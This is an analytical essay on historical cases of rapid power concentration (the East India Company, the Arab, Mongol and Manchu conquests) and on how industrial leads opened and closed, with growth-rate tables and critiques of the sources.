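European infantry drill at first gave small forces a large advantage. Near Madras in 1746, about 1,000 French and French-trained Indian soldiers routed some 10,000 men of the nawab of Arcot. Indian rulers responded by hiring Europeans to teach the same methods. Haidar Ali, a general who took control of Mysore in southern India in 1761, built up disciplined infantry alongside his excellent cavalry. He and his son Tipu Sultan cast their own cannon under European supervision and used iron-cased rockets, which the British later copied. In 1769 Haidar marched to the outskirts of Madras and dictated peace terms, and in 1780 he destroyed a Company force of nearly 4,000 at Pollilur.

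Mahadji Sindhia, the most powerful Maratha ruler in the north, employed a Savoyard officer, Benoît de Boigne, from 1784. De Boigne raised brigades of drilled infantry and set up foundries to arm them. Arthur Wellesley, the future Duke of Wellington, beat these troops at Assaye in 1803, but they helped to inflict nearly 1,600 casualties on his 9,500 men. That was about 17% of his force, compared with 12% of the Company's force at Buxar. After another victory that year, the British commander in the north wrote that the outcome would have been very doubtful if the Marathas had still had their French officers.

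Most of the officers had left by then. The Company had offered to keep paying British subjects who left Maratha service, and de Boigne's French successor surrendered early in the war. Hiring foreign experts spreads knowledge quickly, but an enemy can hire those experts away.

Roy thinks the difference in finance was more fundamental. By the 1790s, he argues, both sides had much the same military knowledge, and the Company may not have had the larger army in the most important battles. But a much higher proportion of its soldiers were regulars, whom it paid on time and later pensioned. When Haidar ran short of money, he paid his cavalry for fewer days of service and expected them to make up the difference by plunder. Most of these states spent a similar share of their revenue on war, 81% for the Company in the late 1790s and about 80% for the Peshwa around 1780. The Company had more revenue,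 and it was easier to collect. Bengal yielded about £52 per square mile in 1795, whereas the part of Mysore that the British restored to its old dynasty in 1799 yielded £14.

Fertile land cannot be the whole explanation, because the nawabs had ruled the same land and lost it. Roy also argues that Indian rulers paid their commanders with rights to collect taxes, so each long war left the ruler with less revenue and more independent subordinates. Even de Boigne's brigades lived on taxes from a district assigned to him, which the Company captured in 1803. Tipu tried to tax farmers directly and issued stern regulations to his officials, but he could not remove the village officers on whom collection depended. The Company had no old comrades or clans to reward, and from 1793 it treated the landlords of Bengal as owners and auctioned off their estates if they failed to pay their taxes.

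For a time, Tipu was catching up with the Company in revenue. Mysore's income rose from about £0.8 million in 1770 to £2.8 million in 1792, or nearly 6% a year, which was faster than the Company's. Like the Company's growth, this came largely from conquest. Tipu then lost half his territory to an alliance of the Company, Hyderabad and the Marathas, and in 1799 the British stormed his capital and killed him. The Marathas had helped to remove the only other power that could have tied down the Company's army. The Company fought them in 1803, while one of their leading houses, the Holkars, stayed out of the war, and finally defeated them in 1817–18.

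The Company could also recover from defeats. It surrendered to a Maratha army in 1779 and was badly beaten at Pollilur a year later, and both times the revenue of Bengal paid for new troops. Neither Mysore nor the Peshwa had a distant, secure province to draw on after a defeat. By 1808 the Company had a standing army of 153,000.

### Sea lanes and land

Portugal took 11 years to get from its first landing in India to naval dominance at Diu, and six more to acquire its main ports. The Company took eight years to get from Plassey to the right to collect Bengal's taxes, and another 53 to become the dominant power in India. It did not conquer Punjab, where Ranjit Singh had also built an army on European lines, until 1849. Counting from 1600, the Company took more than two centuries to become dominant. Kokotajlo's claim that conquerors can succeed without a state behind them fits the Company better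 than it fits Albuquerque, a royal governor who received a fleet from Lisbon every year. But the Company also had help from the Royal Navy and British regiments.

The Portuguese gained control of the sea quickly because a few dozen gunned ships at a few narrow passages could threaten most long-distance trade in the Indian Ocean. Keeping control was expensive because they had to continue patrolling to stop ships from evading them. Rivals could also build or buy similar ships. The Dutch and English arrived around 1600 with stronger fleets, and English ships helped Persia take Hormuz in 1622. The Dutch took Malacca in 1641. The Omanis captured Muscat from the Portuguese in 1650, built a navy partly from captured vessels, and drove the Portuguese out of Mombasa in 1698.

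Revenue from the Company's land paid for the army that guarded it, and British rule in Bengal lasted until 1947. Portugal held Goa until 1961, although Britain kept a garrison there for much of the Napoleonic Wars.

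## How did poor peoples on the frontiers of empires conquer them?

The East India Company could draw on money, ships and soldiers from one of the richest countries in the world, but the Arabs in the seventh century, the Mongols in the thirteenth and the Manchus in the seventeenth came from poor, thinly populated lands on the edges of the states they overthrew. Each people had recently united after generations of internal fighting.

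### The Arabs, 632–651

By the time Muhammad died in 632, most of Arabia had a single government for the first time. The peninsula had perhaps 5 million people, and its tribes had lived partly by raiding one another. Islam forbade Muslims to raid other Muslims, which may help explain why Muhammad's successors soon sent the tribes' fighting men north against the Byzantine (eastern Roman) and Persian empires.

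The Byzantine and Persian empires had fought each other from 602 to 628. Persia held Syria and Egypt for over a decade, and then the Byzantines invaded Mesopotamia and Persian nobles killed their king. Persia had at least eight rulers in the next four years. One of them probably died of plague, which had returned to the region repeatedly since 541. Both empires had also dismissed the Arab client kings who used to guard their desert borders.

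The Arab armies were small. At the Yarmuk river in 636, perhaps 20,000 to 40,000 Arabs destroyed a Byzantine army that was probably not much larger, though chroniclers put it at 100,000 men or more. At about the same time, another 10,000 to 30,000 Arabs beat the main Persian army at Qadisiyya in Iraq. The invasion that conquered Egypt between 639 and 642 began with about 4,000 men. The last Persian king died in 651 while fleeing.

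The Arabs had no better weapons than their enemies and fought mostly on foot. Their camels let them cross deserts where neither empire's army could follow, so they could choose when to fight and had somewhere safe to retreat. They also offered towns easy terms, usually a tax in return for keeping their property and religion. After Yarmuk the Byzantine emperor could not afford another army of that size and abandoned Syria.

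### The Mongols, 1206–1279

In 1206 an assembly of steppe leaders gave the title Genghis Khan to Temüjin, who had spent some twenty years defeating his rivals. He broke up the tribes he had beaten and distributed their men among about 95 units of nominally a thousand each, under commanders who owed their rank to him. Mongolia had about a million people, but nearly every man could ride and shoot from boyhood, so about one person in ten could serve, compared with well under one in fifty in China.

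Mongol archers shot from horseback with powerful bows, and each man brought several spare horses. They could outrun heavier cavalry, or pretend to flee and then turn on their pursuers. None of this helped much against city walls or on the rivers of southern China, so the Mongols recruited people who knew how to fight there. The twin cities of Xiangyang and Fancheng, which blocked the route south, held out from 1268 until 1273, when heavy stone-throwing machines built by two engineers from the Middle East broke their defences, while a fleet that a Chinese defector had helped to create cut off supplies.

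In 1206 China consisted of three states. The Jurchen, a people from Manchuria, ruled the north as the Jin dynasty, the Tanguts held the north-west, and the Song dynasty held the south. The Song helped the Mongols destroy the Jin in 1234, and the Mongols attacked the Song the following year. They completed the conquest in 1279, with an army that was by then largely Chinese.

The Khwarazmian empire, in Iran and Central Asia, fell much faster. According to *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities* (Taagepera, 1997), it nearly tripled in size, from 1.25 million square kilometres in 1200 to 3.6 million in 1218, the year before the Mongols invaded. Its shah did not trust his new subjects or his generals enough to keep his army together, so he scattered it among the cities, and the Mongols took them one by one.

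### The Manchus, 1618–1683

The Jurchen who later took the name Manchu were farmers, hunters and traders rather than nomads. Nurhaci, the chief of one small group, began to unite them in 1583. Like Genghis Khan, he organised his followers into units that cut across the old clans. These units, called banners, enrolled whole families and supplied soldiers. In 1618 he attacked the Ming empire, which had more than 150 million people, while his own state had perhaps half a million. In 1619 the Ming sent about 100,000 men against him in four columns, and he defeated three of them in turn with perhaps 60,000 men.

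The Manchus also had to learn to attack fortresses. Cannon of European design drove Nurhaci back from the town of Ningyuan in 1626. His successor had Chinese gunners cast similar cannon in 1631, and two years later a mutinous Ming officer, Kong Youde, defected to the Manchus with his troops and artillery.

A rebellion inside China brought down the Ming. To pay for the war in Manchuria, the government had repeatedly raised taxes during years of drought and famine, and it still could not pay its soldiers. Deserters and dismissed postal workers joined the rebels. One of the postal workers, Li Zicheng, captured Beijing in April 1644, and the emperor hanged himself. The Ming general Wu Sangui, who was guarding the pass at the eastern end of the Great Wall, then let the Manchus through to fight Li. The Manchu army probably numbered around 100,000, including many Chinese and Mongols. By one count,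 only 16% of the adult men in the banners, the Manchus' military and administrative units, were Manchu in 1648. Chinese troops did much of the fighting in the south, where Wu later rebelled against the Manchus. The last Ming loyalists, on Taiwan, surrendered in 1683.

### How quickly did the conquerors gain subjects?

These population figures are round guesses. The last column assumes that the conquerors' population grew 0.3 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, which is a generous gap for the centuries before 1700.

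| Conquerors | Period | People ruled at the start | People ruled at the end | Growth a year | Years to make the same relative gain at a gap of 0.3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabs | 632–651 | 5 million | 20 million | 7.3% | 460 |
| Mongols | 1206–1279 | 1 million | 90 million | 6.2% | 1,500 |
| Manchus | 1618–1683 | 0.5 million | 125 million | 8.5% | 1,840 |

Better population figures would change these rates but not the conclusion. If the multiple is wrong by a factor of two, the yearly rate shifts by about one percentage point for the Mongols and the Manchus, and by 3.6 points for the Arabs, because their conquest was so short. Even the lowest rate this allows, about 3.6% for the Arabs, is more than twice the growth rate of Holland's total output in its best century. The Arab population figure is probably about right, since Taagepera gives the Arab Caliphate about 34 million people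 in 800, when it also ruled parts of Central Asia and the Indus valley.

The conquests look slower when measured in land. By Taagepera's estimates, Mongol territory grew from 4 million square kilometres in 1206 to 22 million in 1280, or 2.3% a year. Most of this land was steppe and forest with very few people. Conquering the Song added only about a tenth to the empire's area but may have doubled its population. In 800, the Caliphate had more than twice as much land as Tang China but a third fewer people.

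Most empires seem to have grown much more slowly. Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, fitted a growth curve to 168 empires and estimated that an empire without strong neighbours would expand by about 1.1% a year. But he measured size by counting the modern countries inside each empire's borders, which is a poor measure here because all of China counts as one.

### How long the empires lasted

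Taagepera measured the areas of empires mainly from historical atlases. He defined an empire's rise time as the years it took to grow from 20% to 80% of its greatest stable area, and its duration as the years it spent above half that area. For 78 large states that had ended, the median duration was 130 years, and it had not changed over five thousand years. States that rose more slowly tended to last longer, roughly following D = 25√R, where D is the duration and R the rise time, but the correlation was weak.

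Taagepera and Nemčok (2024) list 98 major empires in *Empires*. *Growth–Decline Patterns and Durations of Empires*, another chapter of the same book, gives a duration of 180 years for the largest empires and 100 years when the list includes lesser states.

Drawing straight lines between the dates in Taagepera's 1997 data gives these approximate figures for the three conquests:

| Empire | Rise time (years) | Duration (years) | Duration according to the formula |
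|---|---|---|---|
| Caliphate | 65 | 185 | 200 |
| Mongols | 40 | 85 | 160 |
| Manchus (Qing dynasty) | 110 | 250 | 260 |

(Taagepera himself gives the Manchus a rise time of 140 years, and he counts modern China as a continuation of their state.) The order is as he would expect, but the Mongol empire lasted only about half as long as the formula predicts. Even 85 years is generous, because it counts the empire as lasting until 1310, when its area in his data falls from 24 million to 11 million square kilometres. He notes that some of its parts had governed themselves since 1260, and counting only to that date would reduce the duration to 36 years.

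The atlases cause other problems. Book and Sword's *Be Careful with Rein Taagepera’s Lists of Largest Empires* (2020) traces his area for the Persian empire of Cyrus and Darius, 5.5 million square kilometres, to an anonymous 1968 atlas. Adding up the modern countries on the same land gives 6.9 million. Taagepera's lists also include a Median empire of 2.8 million square kilometres in about 585 BC, which most specialists now think never existed. Mapmakers have to decide whether a ruler controlled the deserts between his towns, and kings usually claimed more than they governed. Taagepera discussed these difficulties and gave margins of error, but later users tended to copy only his central figures. His 1997 article also calls Tibet the world's largest state around 800, although its own data give the Caliphate almost twice Tibet's area that year.

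Errors like these could easily move a rise time by decades, but they could hardly make a slow conquest look fast. Historians know the dates of the main Arab and Mongol campaigns, which come from chronicles, far better than they know the borders.

Ciliberti, who used a different list, found that empires lasted a median of 210 years from foundation to end. He also found that an empire's chance of collapse did not depend on its age. Many collapsed while they were still large.

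### Why large empires arose near the steppe

The ecologist Peter Turchin tried to explain why frontiers like these produced so many conquerors. In *A theory for formation of large empires* (2009), he counted more than sixty states before 1800 that controlled at least a million square kilometres. Over 90% of them arose inside or next to the belt of dry land that runs from the Sahara to the Gobi desert.

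Turchin's mirror-empires model starts with the difficulty of taxing nomads, who fight well, can move their wealth out of reach, and own livestock, which is harder to store than grain. A nomad leader who wants to reward a large following therefore has to take goods from farmers, by plunder, tribute or control of trade routes. A bigger farming state offers more to take but is harder to threaten, so nomads have to combine in larger groups. Farming states on the border then have to grow to defend themselves, and each side's growth pushes the other to grow further. Turchin notes that fourteen of fifteen unifications of China began in the north, near the steppe, and only the Ming dynasty's began in the south.

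Several later models support him. Discover reports on one that accounts for two thirds of the variation in where large states appeared between 1500 BC and AD 1500, mostly through the spread of military technology from the steppe. Bennett's simulation of competing states, in *Exploring Alternative Ancient Histories*, reproduced the timing and size of the Persian, Roman, Han and other empires. But he gave the model the historical dates, places and estimated strengths of the nomad threat, so the match in timing is less surprising.

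Farming began early in Egypt, Mesopotamia, northern India and northern China, which lie in or beside the dry belt, so large states might have arisen there even without nomads. A later study, *Duration of agriculture and distance from the steppe*, found that both factors predict where large societies developed. The list Turchin used for his test also leaves out overseas empires such as Spain's and Britain's, which did not arise on steppe frontiers.

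Turchin's data also depend heavily on Taagepera's. Book and Sword's *A Correction on Lists of Empires* reports that 59 of the 65 empires in the later lists came from Taagepera, and that revisions changed many of the areas by around half without explanation. Removing the doubtful Median empire would hardly change the 90% figure, but it would weaken Turchin's account of how the first very large empires arose.

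The Mongols fit the model badly. It predicts that the largest nomad confederations form beside the largest farming states, but around 1200 China was divided, and the Jin, then the world's largest empire by Taagepera's figures, covered only 2.3 million square kilometres. The Mongol empire grew to roughly ten times that size. Turchin acknowledges that the match between nomad and Chinese empires was imperfect and accepts that empires could form in other ways.

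His theory is better at explaining where large powers formed than at predicting conquests. Peoples from the north threatened China for more than two thousand years, but they occupied the whole country only twice, under the Mongols and the Manchus. Much more often they raided it, extorted tribute or conquered only the north.

### How the conquerors lost their advantage

Genghis Khan divided his lands and peoples among his sons' families. His grandsons Kublai and Ariq Böke fought each other for the throne from 1260, and the western parts of the empire were soon at war with one another. The Caliphate broke up more gradually. Spain seceded in 756 and North Africa in 800. Taagepera puts the land under the caliphs' own control in 885 at 1.8 million square kilometres, and the land where local rulers merely acknowledged them at 8.3 million. The Manchus kept a single line of emperors and never partitioned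 their realm, which may be one reason their empire lasted longest.

All three groups were too few to run the countries they conquered. The first Arab governors left tax collection to Greek- and Persian-speaking clerks, and the government switched to Arabic only around 700. As their subjects converted to Islam and entered the army and the administration, Arab tribesmen lost their special position. In the 830s the caliph stopped paying the tribesmen in Egypt and relied increasingly on Turkish slave soldiers. In northern China, some Mongols reportedly proposed turning farmland into pasture, but an official who had served the Jin persuaded the khan around 1230 that taxing the farmers would bring in more. The Manchus restored the Chinese civil service examinations in 1646 and paired Chinese with Manchu officials at the top of the ministries. By the mid-eighteenth century the emperor was complaining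 that many bannermen could no longer shoot or speak Manchu properly, and in the 1850s the dynasty needed Chinese provincial armies to defeat the Taiping rebels.

Absorption deprived the Manchus of their separate military strength but probably made their dynasty more secure. Chinese officials had good reason to support the dynasty, which survived until 1912.

People without pasture were slow to copy mounted archers, because they could not easily raise boys on horseback. Taagepera notes that light cavalry transformed warfare in the Middle East around 600 BC but did not have the same effect in China for another 400 years. One solution was to buy soldiers from the steppe. The Mamluks of Egypt, most of whom came from the steppe as slaves, defeated a Mongol army in 1260. Moscow paid tribute to the Mongols for more than two centuries, then used horsemen and cannon to capture Kazan, a Mongol successor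 state, in 1552. In the 1750s the Qing, themselves conquerors from the frontier, used guns, cavalry and long supply lines to destroy the Zunghars, the last great steppe power.

### The homelands stayed poor

Conquest did little for the conquerors' homelands. The caliphs moved their capital out of Arabia within a generation, first to Iraq and then to Damascus. Kublai moved his from Mongolia to Beijing, and the Mongols who stayed behind depended on grain from China. Most Manchus left for Beijing or for garrisons in the provinces, and much of Manchuria remained thinly settled until Chinese farmers arrived in large numbers in the nineteenth century.

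The total wealth of conquered countries often fell as well. The Mongols, for example, gained power over China while its economy shrank. Chinese records suggest that the Jin and Song states together had more than 100 million people around 1200, while the Mongol census of 1290 counted about 59 million. The census missed many people, but historians agree that the north suffered enormous losses.

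## How fast did gaps open after industrialisation, and how fast did they close?

The Mongols and the Manchus grew powerful by conquering economies that often shrank in the process. Britain also relied partly on conquest, as in Bengal, but from the later eighteenth century its own output grew faster than any European or Asian rival's.

### Britain's growth, 1760–1870

The new machines took decades to raise output much. Richard Arkwright patented his water-powered spinning frame in 1769, the same year that James Watt patented his improved steam engine. Broadberry and van Leeuwen (2010), in *British Economic Growth and the Business Cycle, 1700-1870*, estimated British output year by year and compared ten-year averages to smooth out booms and slumps. Growth is in per cent a year:

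| Period | Total output | Population | GDP per head | Industrial output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700s–1760s | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| 1760s–1780s | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 1.04 |
| 1780s–1800s | 1.66 | 1.10 | 0.56 | 2.01 |
| 1800s–1830s | 1.86 | 1.44 | 0.42 | 2.87 |
| 1830s–1860s | 2.40 | 1.21 | 1.20 | 2.91 |

Between 1760 and 1870 Britain's total output rose almost sevenfold, but its GDP per head only doubled. Until the 1830s GDP per head grew no faster than in the half-century after the Black Death, but unlike then, the population was also growing quickly. Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*, argues that Britain pulled ahead mainly because its income seldom fell.

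On Angus Maddison's figures, Britain's total output nearly tripled between 1820 and 1870, while China's fell by about a sixth, partly because of the Taiping rebellion, which killed 20 million people or more. The growth gap was 2.4 percentage points a year, compared with less than 0.2 points between 1700 and 1820. Britain's economy went from a sixth the size of China's to just over half. It was still slightly smaller than China's in 1913.

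### Shares of world manufacturing

Britain overtook China much sooner in manufacturing than in total output. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated each region's percentage of world manufacturing, counting handicrafts as well as factory goods. These are his shares as they appear in Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide*:

| Region | 1750 | 1800 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 |
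|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1.9 | 4.3 | 19.9 | 22.9 | 18.5 |
| Europe, including the UK | 23.2 | 28.1 | 53.2 | 61.3 | 62.0 |
| China | 32.8 | 33.3 | 19.7 | 12.5 | 6.2 |
| South Asia | 24.5 | 19.7 | 8.6 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| United States | 0.1 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 23.6 |
| Germany | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 13.2 |

In 1750 China's manufacturing output was about 17 times Britain's, and by 1860 the two were level. Britain's output grew 1.6 percentage points a year faster than China's between 1750 and 1800, and 3.4 points faster between 1800 and 1860, which is enough to double Britain's output relative to China's every twenty years. Compared with South Asia's, Britain's output grew 2.1 points a year faster in the first period and 3.9 points faster in the second.

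Nobody recorded manufacturing output in China or India in 1750, so the early shares are guesses. But the average growth gap with China from 1750 to 1860 was 2.6 points, and an error of a factor of 1.5 in the 1750 ratio would change it by less than 0.4. That is a small part of this gap, though it would be a large error for the sixteenth century.

Part of the shift was an absolute decline in Asia. Bairoch's estimates of manufacturing output per person, printed in Macmillan's *A History of Western Society*, set Britain's 1900 level at 100. On that scale, China fell from 8 in 1750 to 4 in 1860, and India from 7 to 3, as machine-made cloth displaced hand spinners and weavers. The East India Company ruled most of India as this happened, so no Indian government could protect its textile workers with tariffs. Conquest and industrial growth reinforced each other there, and Bairoch's shares don't show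 how much each contributed.

### Did Britain's share of world output rise eightfold?

In Forethought's essay, Tom Davidson cites an eightfold rise in Britain's share of world GDP, which his footnote gives as 1% in 1500 and 8% in 1900. The rise took four centuries, more than half of which had passed before Watt's patent.

By Maddison's estimates, Britain produced 1.1% of world output in 1500, 2.9% in 1700, 5.2% in 1820 and 9.1% in 1870, after which its share fell. The share grew a little over threefold between 1700 and 1870. Maddison has no figure for 1760, but if the share grew at a steady rate from 1700 to 1820, it was 3.9% in 1760 and rose about 2.3-fold by 1870.

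Davidson projects that a rise like Britain's would give the United States about 70% of world output, but the figure depends on the dates used. The ratio of Britain's output to the rest of the world's rose 3.4-fold between 1700 and 1870, and the same increase would take the United States from 25% of world output to 53%. Measured from 1760, the ratio rose about 2.5-fold, which would take the United States to 45%, short of the half that Davidson thinks a country needs to outgrow everyone else.

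Even the eightfold rise over four centuries is doubtful. Maddison (2003) warned in *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* that his estimates for years before 1820 involve more conjecture, and newer research puts English income per head in 1500 about 50% higher than he did. If the world total stayed the same, that correction alone would reduce the rise to a little over fivefold.

Britain's share of world manufacturing rose tenfold in only 110 years. The American share of world output also rose quickly, from 1.8% in 1820 to 8.9% in 1870 and 18.9% in 1913, according to MDWiki's *List of countries by largest historical GDP*, so it probably passed eight times its 1820 level in the late 1890s. The American population grew from about 10 million to 76 million between 1820 and 1900, through births, immigration and the settlement of land taken from native peoples and Mexico. Some of that rise came from taking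 territory, and little of it would be repeated in a country that gained only a new technology.

### The First Opium War

When Britain defeated China, the Chinese economy was around five times as large as Britain's, and Britain did not match China's manufacturing output until about two decades later. In 1839 the Chinese official Lin Zexu had confiscated and destroyed more than a thousand tonnes of opium that British merchants had smuggled into China from India. Britain sent an expedition to demand compensation and wider trading rights.

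According to the historian Mao Haijian, the expedition began in 1840 with about 7,000 soldiers and sailors and grew to about 20,000 by 1842. The Qing army had some 800,000 men on paper, but they were spread across the empire in small garrisons that also served as police. Troops from a neighbouring province needed a month or more to reach the fighting, roughly as long as a British ship took to arrive from India. The British could also choose where to attack, so at each landing they met only a fraction of the Qing army.

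Their most novel weapon was the *Nemesis*, an iron paddle steamer that the East India Company had bought for the war. It drew only about six feet of water and could tow sailing ships against wind and current. In January 1841 it helped destroy a squadron of war junks near Canton in an afternoon. In the summer of 1842 about ten steamers joined an expedition up the Yangzi that captured Zhenjiang, where the river crosses the Grand Canal, which supplied Beijing with grain. The emperor's representatives agreed to terms at Nanjing in August.

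China ceded Hong Kong, opened five ports to British trade and agreed to pay 21 million silver dollars, about a third of the Qing government's yearly revenue. The British lost 69 men in battle by the usual count, and many more to disease. Chinese casualties probably numbered in the thousands, and some estimates reach 20,000.

The war cost Britain little relative to its output. The part of the payment meant to cover its military expenses was $12 million, or about £2.6 million. Broadberry and van Leeuwen put British output in 1841 at £474 million, so this was about half a per cent of the year's total. Even if the true cost was twice as high, it was close to 1%.

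Industry was only partly responsible for this result. Most of the British guns were on wooden sailing ships much like those of the Napoleonic Wars, and most of the infantry still carried flintlocks, which had reached their full rate of fire around 1750. Steam mattered most on the rivers, where it let the British threaten the food supply of a capital far inland. The lead also had limits, since Britain won ports and trading rights in China but did not try to govern it.

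### Bans on emigrants and machines

Britain tried to stop its industrial methods from spreading abroad. From 1718 the law forbade anyone to recruit skilled workers for employers abroad, and from 1750 the penalty was a £500 fine and a year in prison. Parliament banned the export of some textile tools in 1774 and later added other machinery. It lifted the restrictions on workers in 1824 but banned the export of many kinds of machine, except under licence, until 1843.

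Neither ban stopped British textile technology from spreading. Samuel Slater, who had managed a spinning mill in Derbyshire, sailed for America in 1789 without revealing his trade and rebuilt Arkwright's machines from memory in Rhode Island the following year. William Cockerill, a Lancashire mechanic, was making textile machinery in what is now Belgium by 1800. Francis Cabot Lowell, a Boston merchant, toured British mills in 1810–12 and had a working power loom in Massachusetts by 1814. Arkwright's frame took 21 years to reach an American mill, and the power loom, which Edmund Cartwright patented in 1785, took 29.

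Some followers had little reason to copy British machines at first. Robert Allen, whose account Broadberry summarises, argues that inventors in Britain designed them to save expensive labour and use cheap coal. Allen calculated that a spinning jenny, an early hand-powered machine, returned 38% a year on its cost in Britain and 2.5% in France, and would have lost money in India. Engineers' improvements later made the machines profitable where wages were lower and coal was more expensive. If Allen is right, the bans had little effect on how long Britain's lead lasted, which depended more on how soon the technology became worth copying.

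Germany's first steam railway opened in 1835 with a locomotive from Robert Stephenson's works in Newcastle and an English driver. August Borsig's factory in Berlin built its own locomotive in 1841, and by the mid-1850s it supplied nearly all the new engines on Prussian railways.

### How far behind were Germany and the United States?

Bairoch's figures for output per person can be converted into lead time, the number of years a follower needs to reach the leader's current level. Measured backwards, Britain's lead is the number of years since it was at the follower's current level. German output per person in 1880, for instance, matched Britain's in 1830, so Britain led by 50 years. The other entries assume steady British growth between Bairoch's dates.

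| Year | Germany's lag behind Britain (years) | United States' lag behind Britain (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1860 | 67 | 42 |
| 1880 | 50 | 37 |
| 1900 | 47 | 35 |
| 1913 | 34 | Ahead of Britain |

The number of years by which the United States trailed Britain in output per person hardly changed between 1880 and 1900, then fell to zero within thirteen years. In 1900 British output per person was only 45% above the American level, but Britain had been growing by about 1% a year and had needed 35 years to grow that much. The United States then grew by 4.6% a year and caught up in about a decade. A lead of several decades can therefore disappear quickly if the leader is growing slowly.

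Total output followed a similar pattern. In Maddison's *World GDP, 20 Countries and Regional Totals, 0–1998 A.D*, Germany's GDP rose from $71 billion in 1870 to $237 billion in 1913. It grew 0.9 percentage points a year faster than Britain's and went from 71% of the British level to slightly above it. The American economy was about as large as Britain's in 1870 and more than twice as large by 1913, having grown 2 percentage points a year faster.

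Growth gaps of one or two percentage points a year were enough to end Britain's lead within two generations, without a war. British governments anticipated this and adjusted. In 1902, for example, Britain allied with Japan, which let the British navy keep fewer ships in East Asia as the German navy grew.

### Inventing a technology or spreading it?

Political scientists have long attributed such changes to leading sectors, meaning new industries that grow very fast, such as cotton textiles in the 1780s or chemicals a century later. In this view, one country dominates innovation in the new industry, earns monopoly profits until others copy it, and uses those profits to become the leading economy.

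Ding (2021), in *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers*, argues that the spread of a technology matters more than the profits of inventing it. He focuses on general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which keep improving, have uses throughout the economy and prompt further inventions in the industries that adopt them. They raise productivity slowly, because factories have to be redesigned and workers trained. The first practical industrial dynamo dates from the 1870s, but electricity had little effect on overall American productivity until about fifty years later.

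If leading sectors decide which country pulls ahead, the largest gains should come early, go to the country that innovates first and be concentrated in a few industries. If Ding is right, they should come late, go to whichever country adopts the technology most widely and appear across many industries. On policy, Ding puts less weight on famous inventors and research laboratories than on schools and technical societies that produce large numbers of ordinary engineers.

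Ding tests this on three cases. He attributes Britain's lead in the first industrial revolution more to the spread of iron machinery through its industry than to the profits of cotton. That spread relied on a large supply of skilled mechanics. France could get British machines but had too few people who could maintain and adapt them. In the second industrial revolution, Germany came to make around 90% of the world's synthetic dyes, but the United States, which used machine tools and interchangeable parts widely, became the most productive economy. The third case is the contest between Japan and the United States in information technology. Ding's doctoral thesis finds that Japan's leading sectors grew faster than America's between 1960 and 1990. But American businesses adopted computers more widely, and in the 1990s Japan stopped catching up.

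The Japanese case supports him best, because the country that led the new industries was not the one that used them most widely. British growth also fits his account fairly well. GDP per head grew fastest after 1830, more than sixty years after Arkwright's and Watt's patents, and growth in services sped up along with growth in industry. The economist Walther Hoffmann's older index of British industry had made growth in the early decades look faster. Broadberry and van Leeuwen explain that his data covered only 56% of industrial output and he scaled them up to represent the whole, which roughly doubled the weight of cotton and iron.

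Broadberry thinks the United States and Germany overtook Britain after 1870 mostly by moving workers out of farming and improving their services, while relative productivity in manufacturing changed little. American manufacturing was already more productive than Britain's by the mid-nineteenth century, several decades before the American economy as a whole overtook Britain's. If Broadberry is right, the spread of better machinery through factories cannot explain much of the overtaking between 1870 and 1913, though the spread of railways, telegraphs and typewriters through trade and offices might.

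Ding's thesis also rests on three cases, which leaves a lot of room for choice in how to interpret them. It considers iron, the steam engine and the factory system as candidates for the general-purpose technology of the first industrial revolution, and a theory is hard to refute when the technology can be chosen afterwards. Japan's stagnation in the 1990s followed a collapse in land and share prices, which had little to do with the use of computers in offices.

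Ding's argument is about productivity, but military power can depend on a narrower range of industries. Germany's lead in chemistry did not make it the richest country, but it allowed German factories to produce synthetic nitrates for explosives after the British blockade cut off supplies from Chile in 1914. Without these nitrates, Germany could hardly have fought for four years.

### Japan, 1868–1905

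Japan started further behind than Germany. When a new government took power in Emperor Meiji's name in 1868, Japanese GDP per head was about 23% of Britain's on Maddison's figures. The government abolished the samurai's privileges, introduced conscription in 1873 and hired several thousand foreign engineers, teachers and officers. British engineers built Japan's first railway, which opened in 1872.

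Japan beat China in 1894–95, though the Chinese economy was around five times as large. It gained Taiwan and an indemnity worth more than two years of Qing revenue. In 1904–05 it beat Russia, whose economy was about three times the size of Japan's, and at Tsushima in May 1905 it destroyed most of a Russian fleet that had sailed from the Baltic. Japan went from having hardly any modern forces to defeating a European great power within 37 years.

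Japan's economy had caught up far less than its navy. Income per head was 28% of Britain's in 1913. It had grown about half a percentage point a year faster than Britain's, and at that rate Japan would have needed more than three centuries from 1870 to draw level. Japan could win at sea sooner because a navy is a small part of an economy and can be bought abroad. All four Japanese battleships at Tsushima came from British shipyards, and Japan borrowed much of the cost of its war with Russia in London and New York.

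China had bought modern ships too, including two German-built battleships larger than anything Japan had in 1894. The Japanese fleet was faster and better drilled, and it had enough ammunition. Buying equipment therefore gave an advantage only if officers, mechanics and suppliers could use it. This is close to Ding's point about engineers.

The economists Réka Juhász, Shogo Sakabe and David Weinstein tested whether access to written technical knowledge helped Japan industrialise in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (2024). They counted the technical books available in different languages and identified the industries that stood to gain most from British patents. Worldwide, trade shifted towards those industries only where people had access to written technical knowledge. In Japan the shift began after the government had translated or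 commissioned about as much technical literature as Germans had in 1870.

The Meiji government changed so many things at once that the effect of translation is hard to isolate. Comparing industries helps, because a reform that benefited all of them equally, such as a better currency, would not explain why the industries closest to British patents gained most. Other policies may still have favoured the same industries. If the finding is right, most countries industrialised late partly because their mechanics lacked manuals they could read. A government could remove that obstacle within about two decades, as Japan's did.

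### Faster catch-up after 1945

Japan caught up much faster after the Second World War. Its income per head rose from 20% of the American level in 1950 to 69% in 1973, a growth gap of 5.3 percentage points a year. Some of this growth was recovery from wartime destruction, but Japanese firms also licensed American technology on a large scale and sold to the American market.

China began a similar process in 1978, when its leaders started to let farmers sell their surplus and opened parts of the coast to foreign companies. According to official figures, its economy grew by 9.6% a year until 2003. Maddison thought they understated inflation and estimated 7.9%. The American economy grew by about 2.9% a year over the same period, so the gap was between 5.0 and 6.7 points, enough for China to double its size relative to the United States every 11 to 15 years. Its economy passed the American one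 in 2014, measured at purchasing power parity, 36 years after the reforms began.

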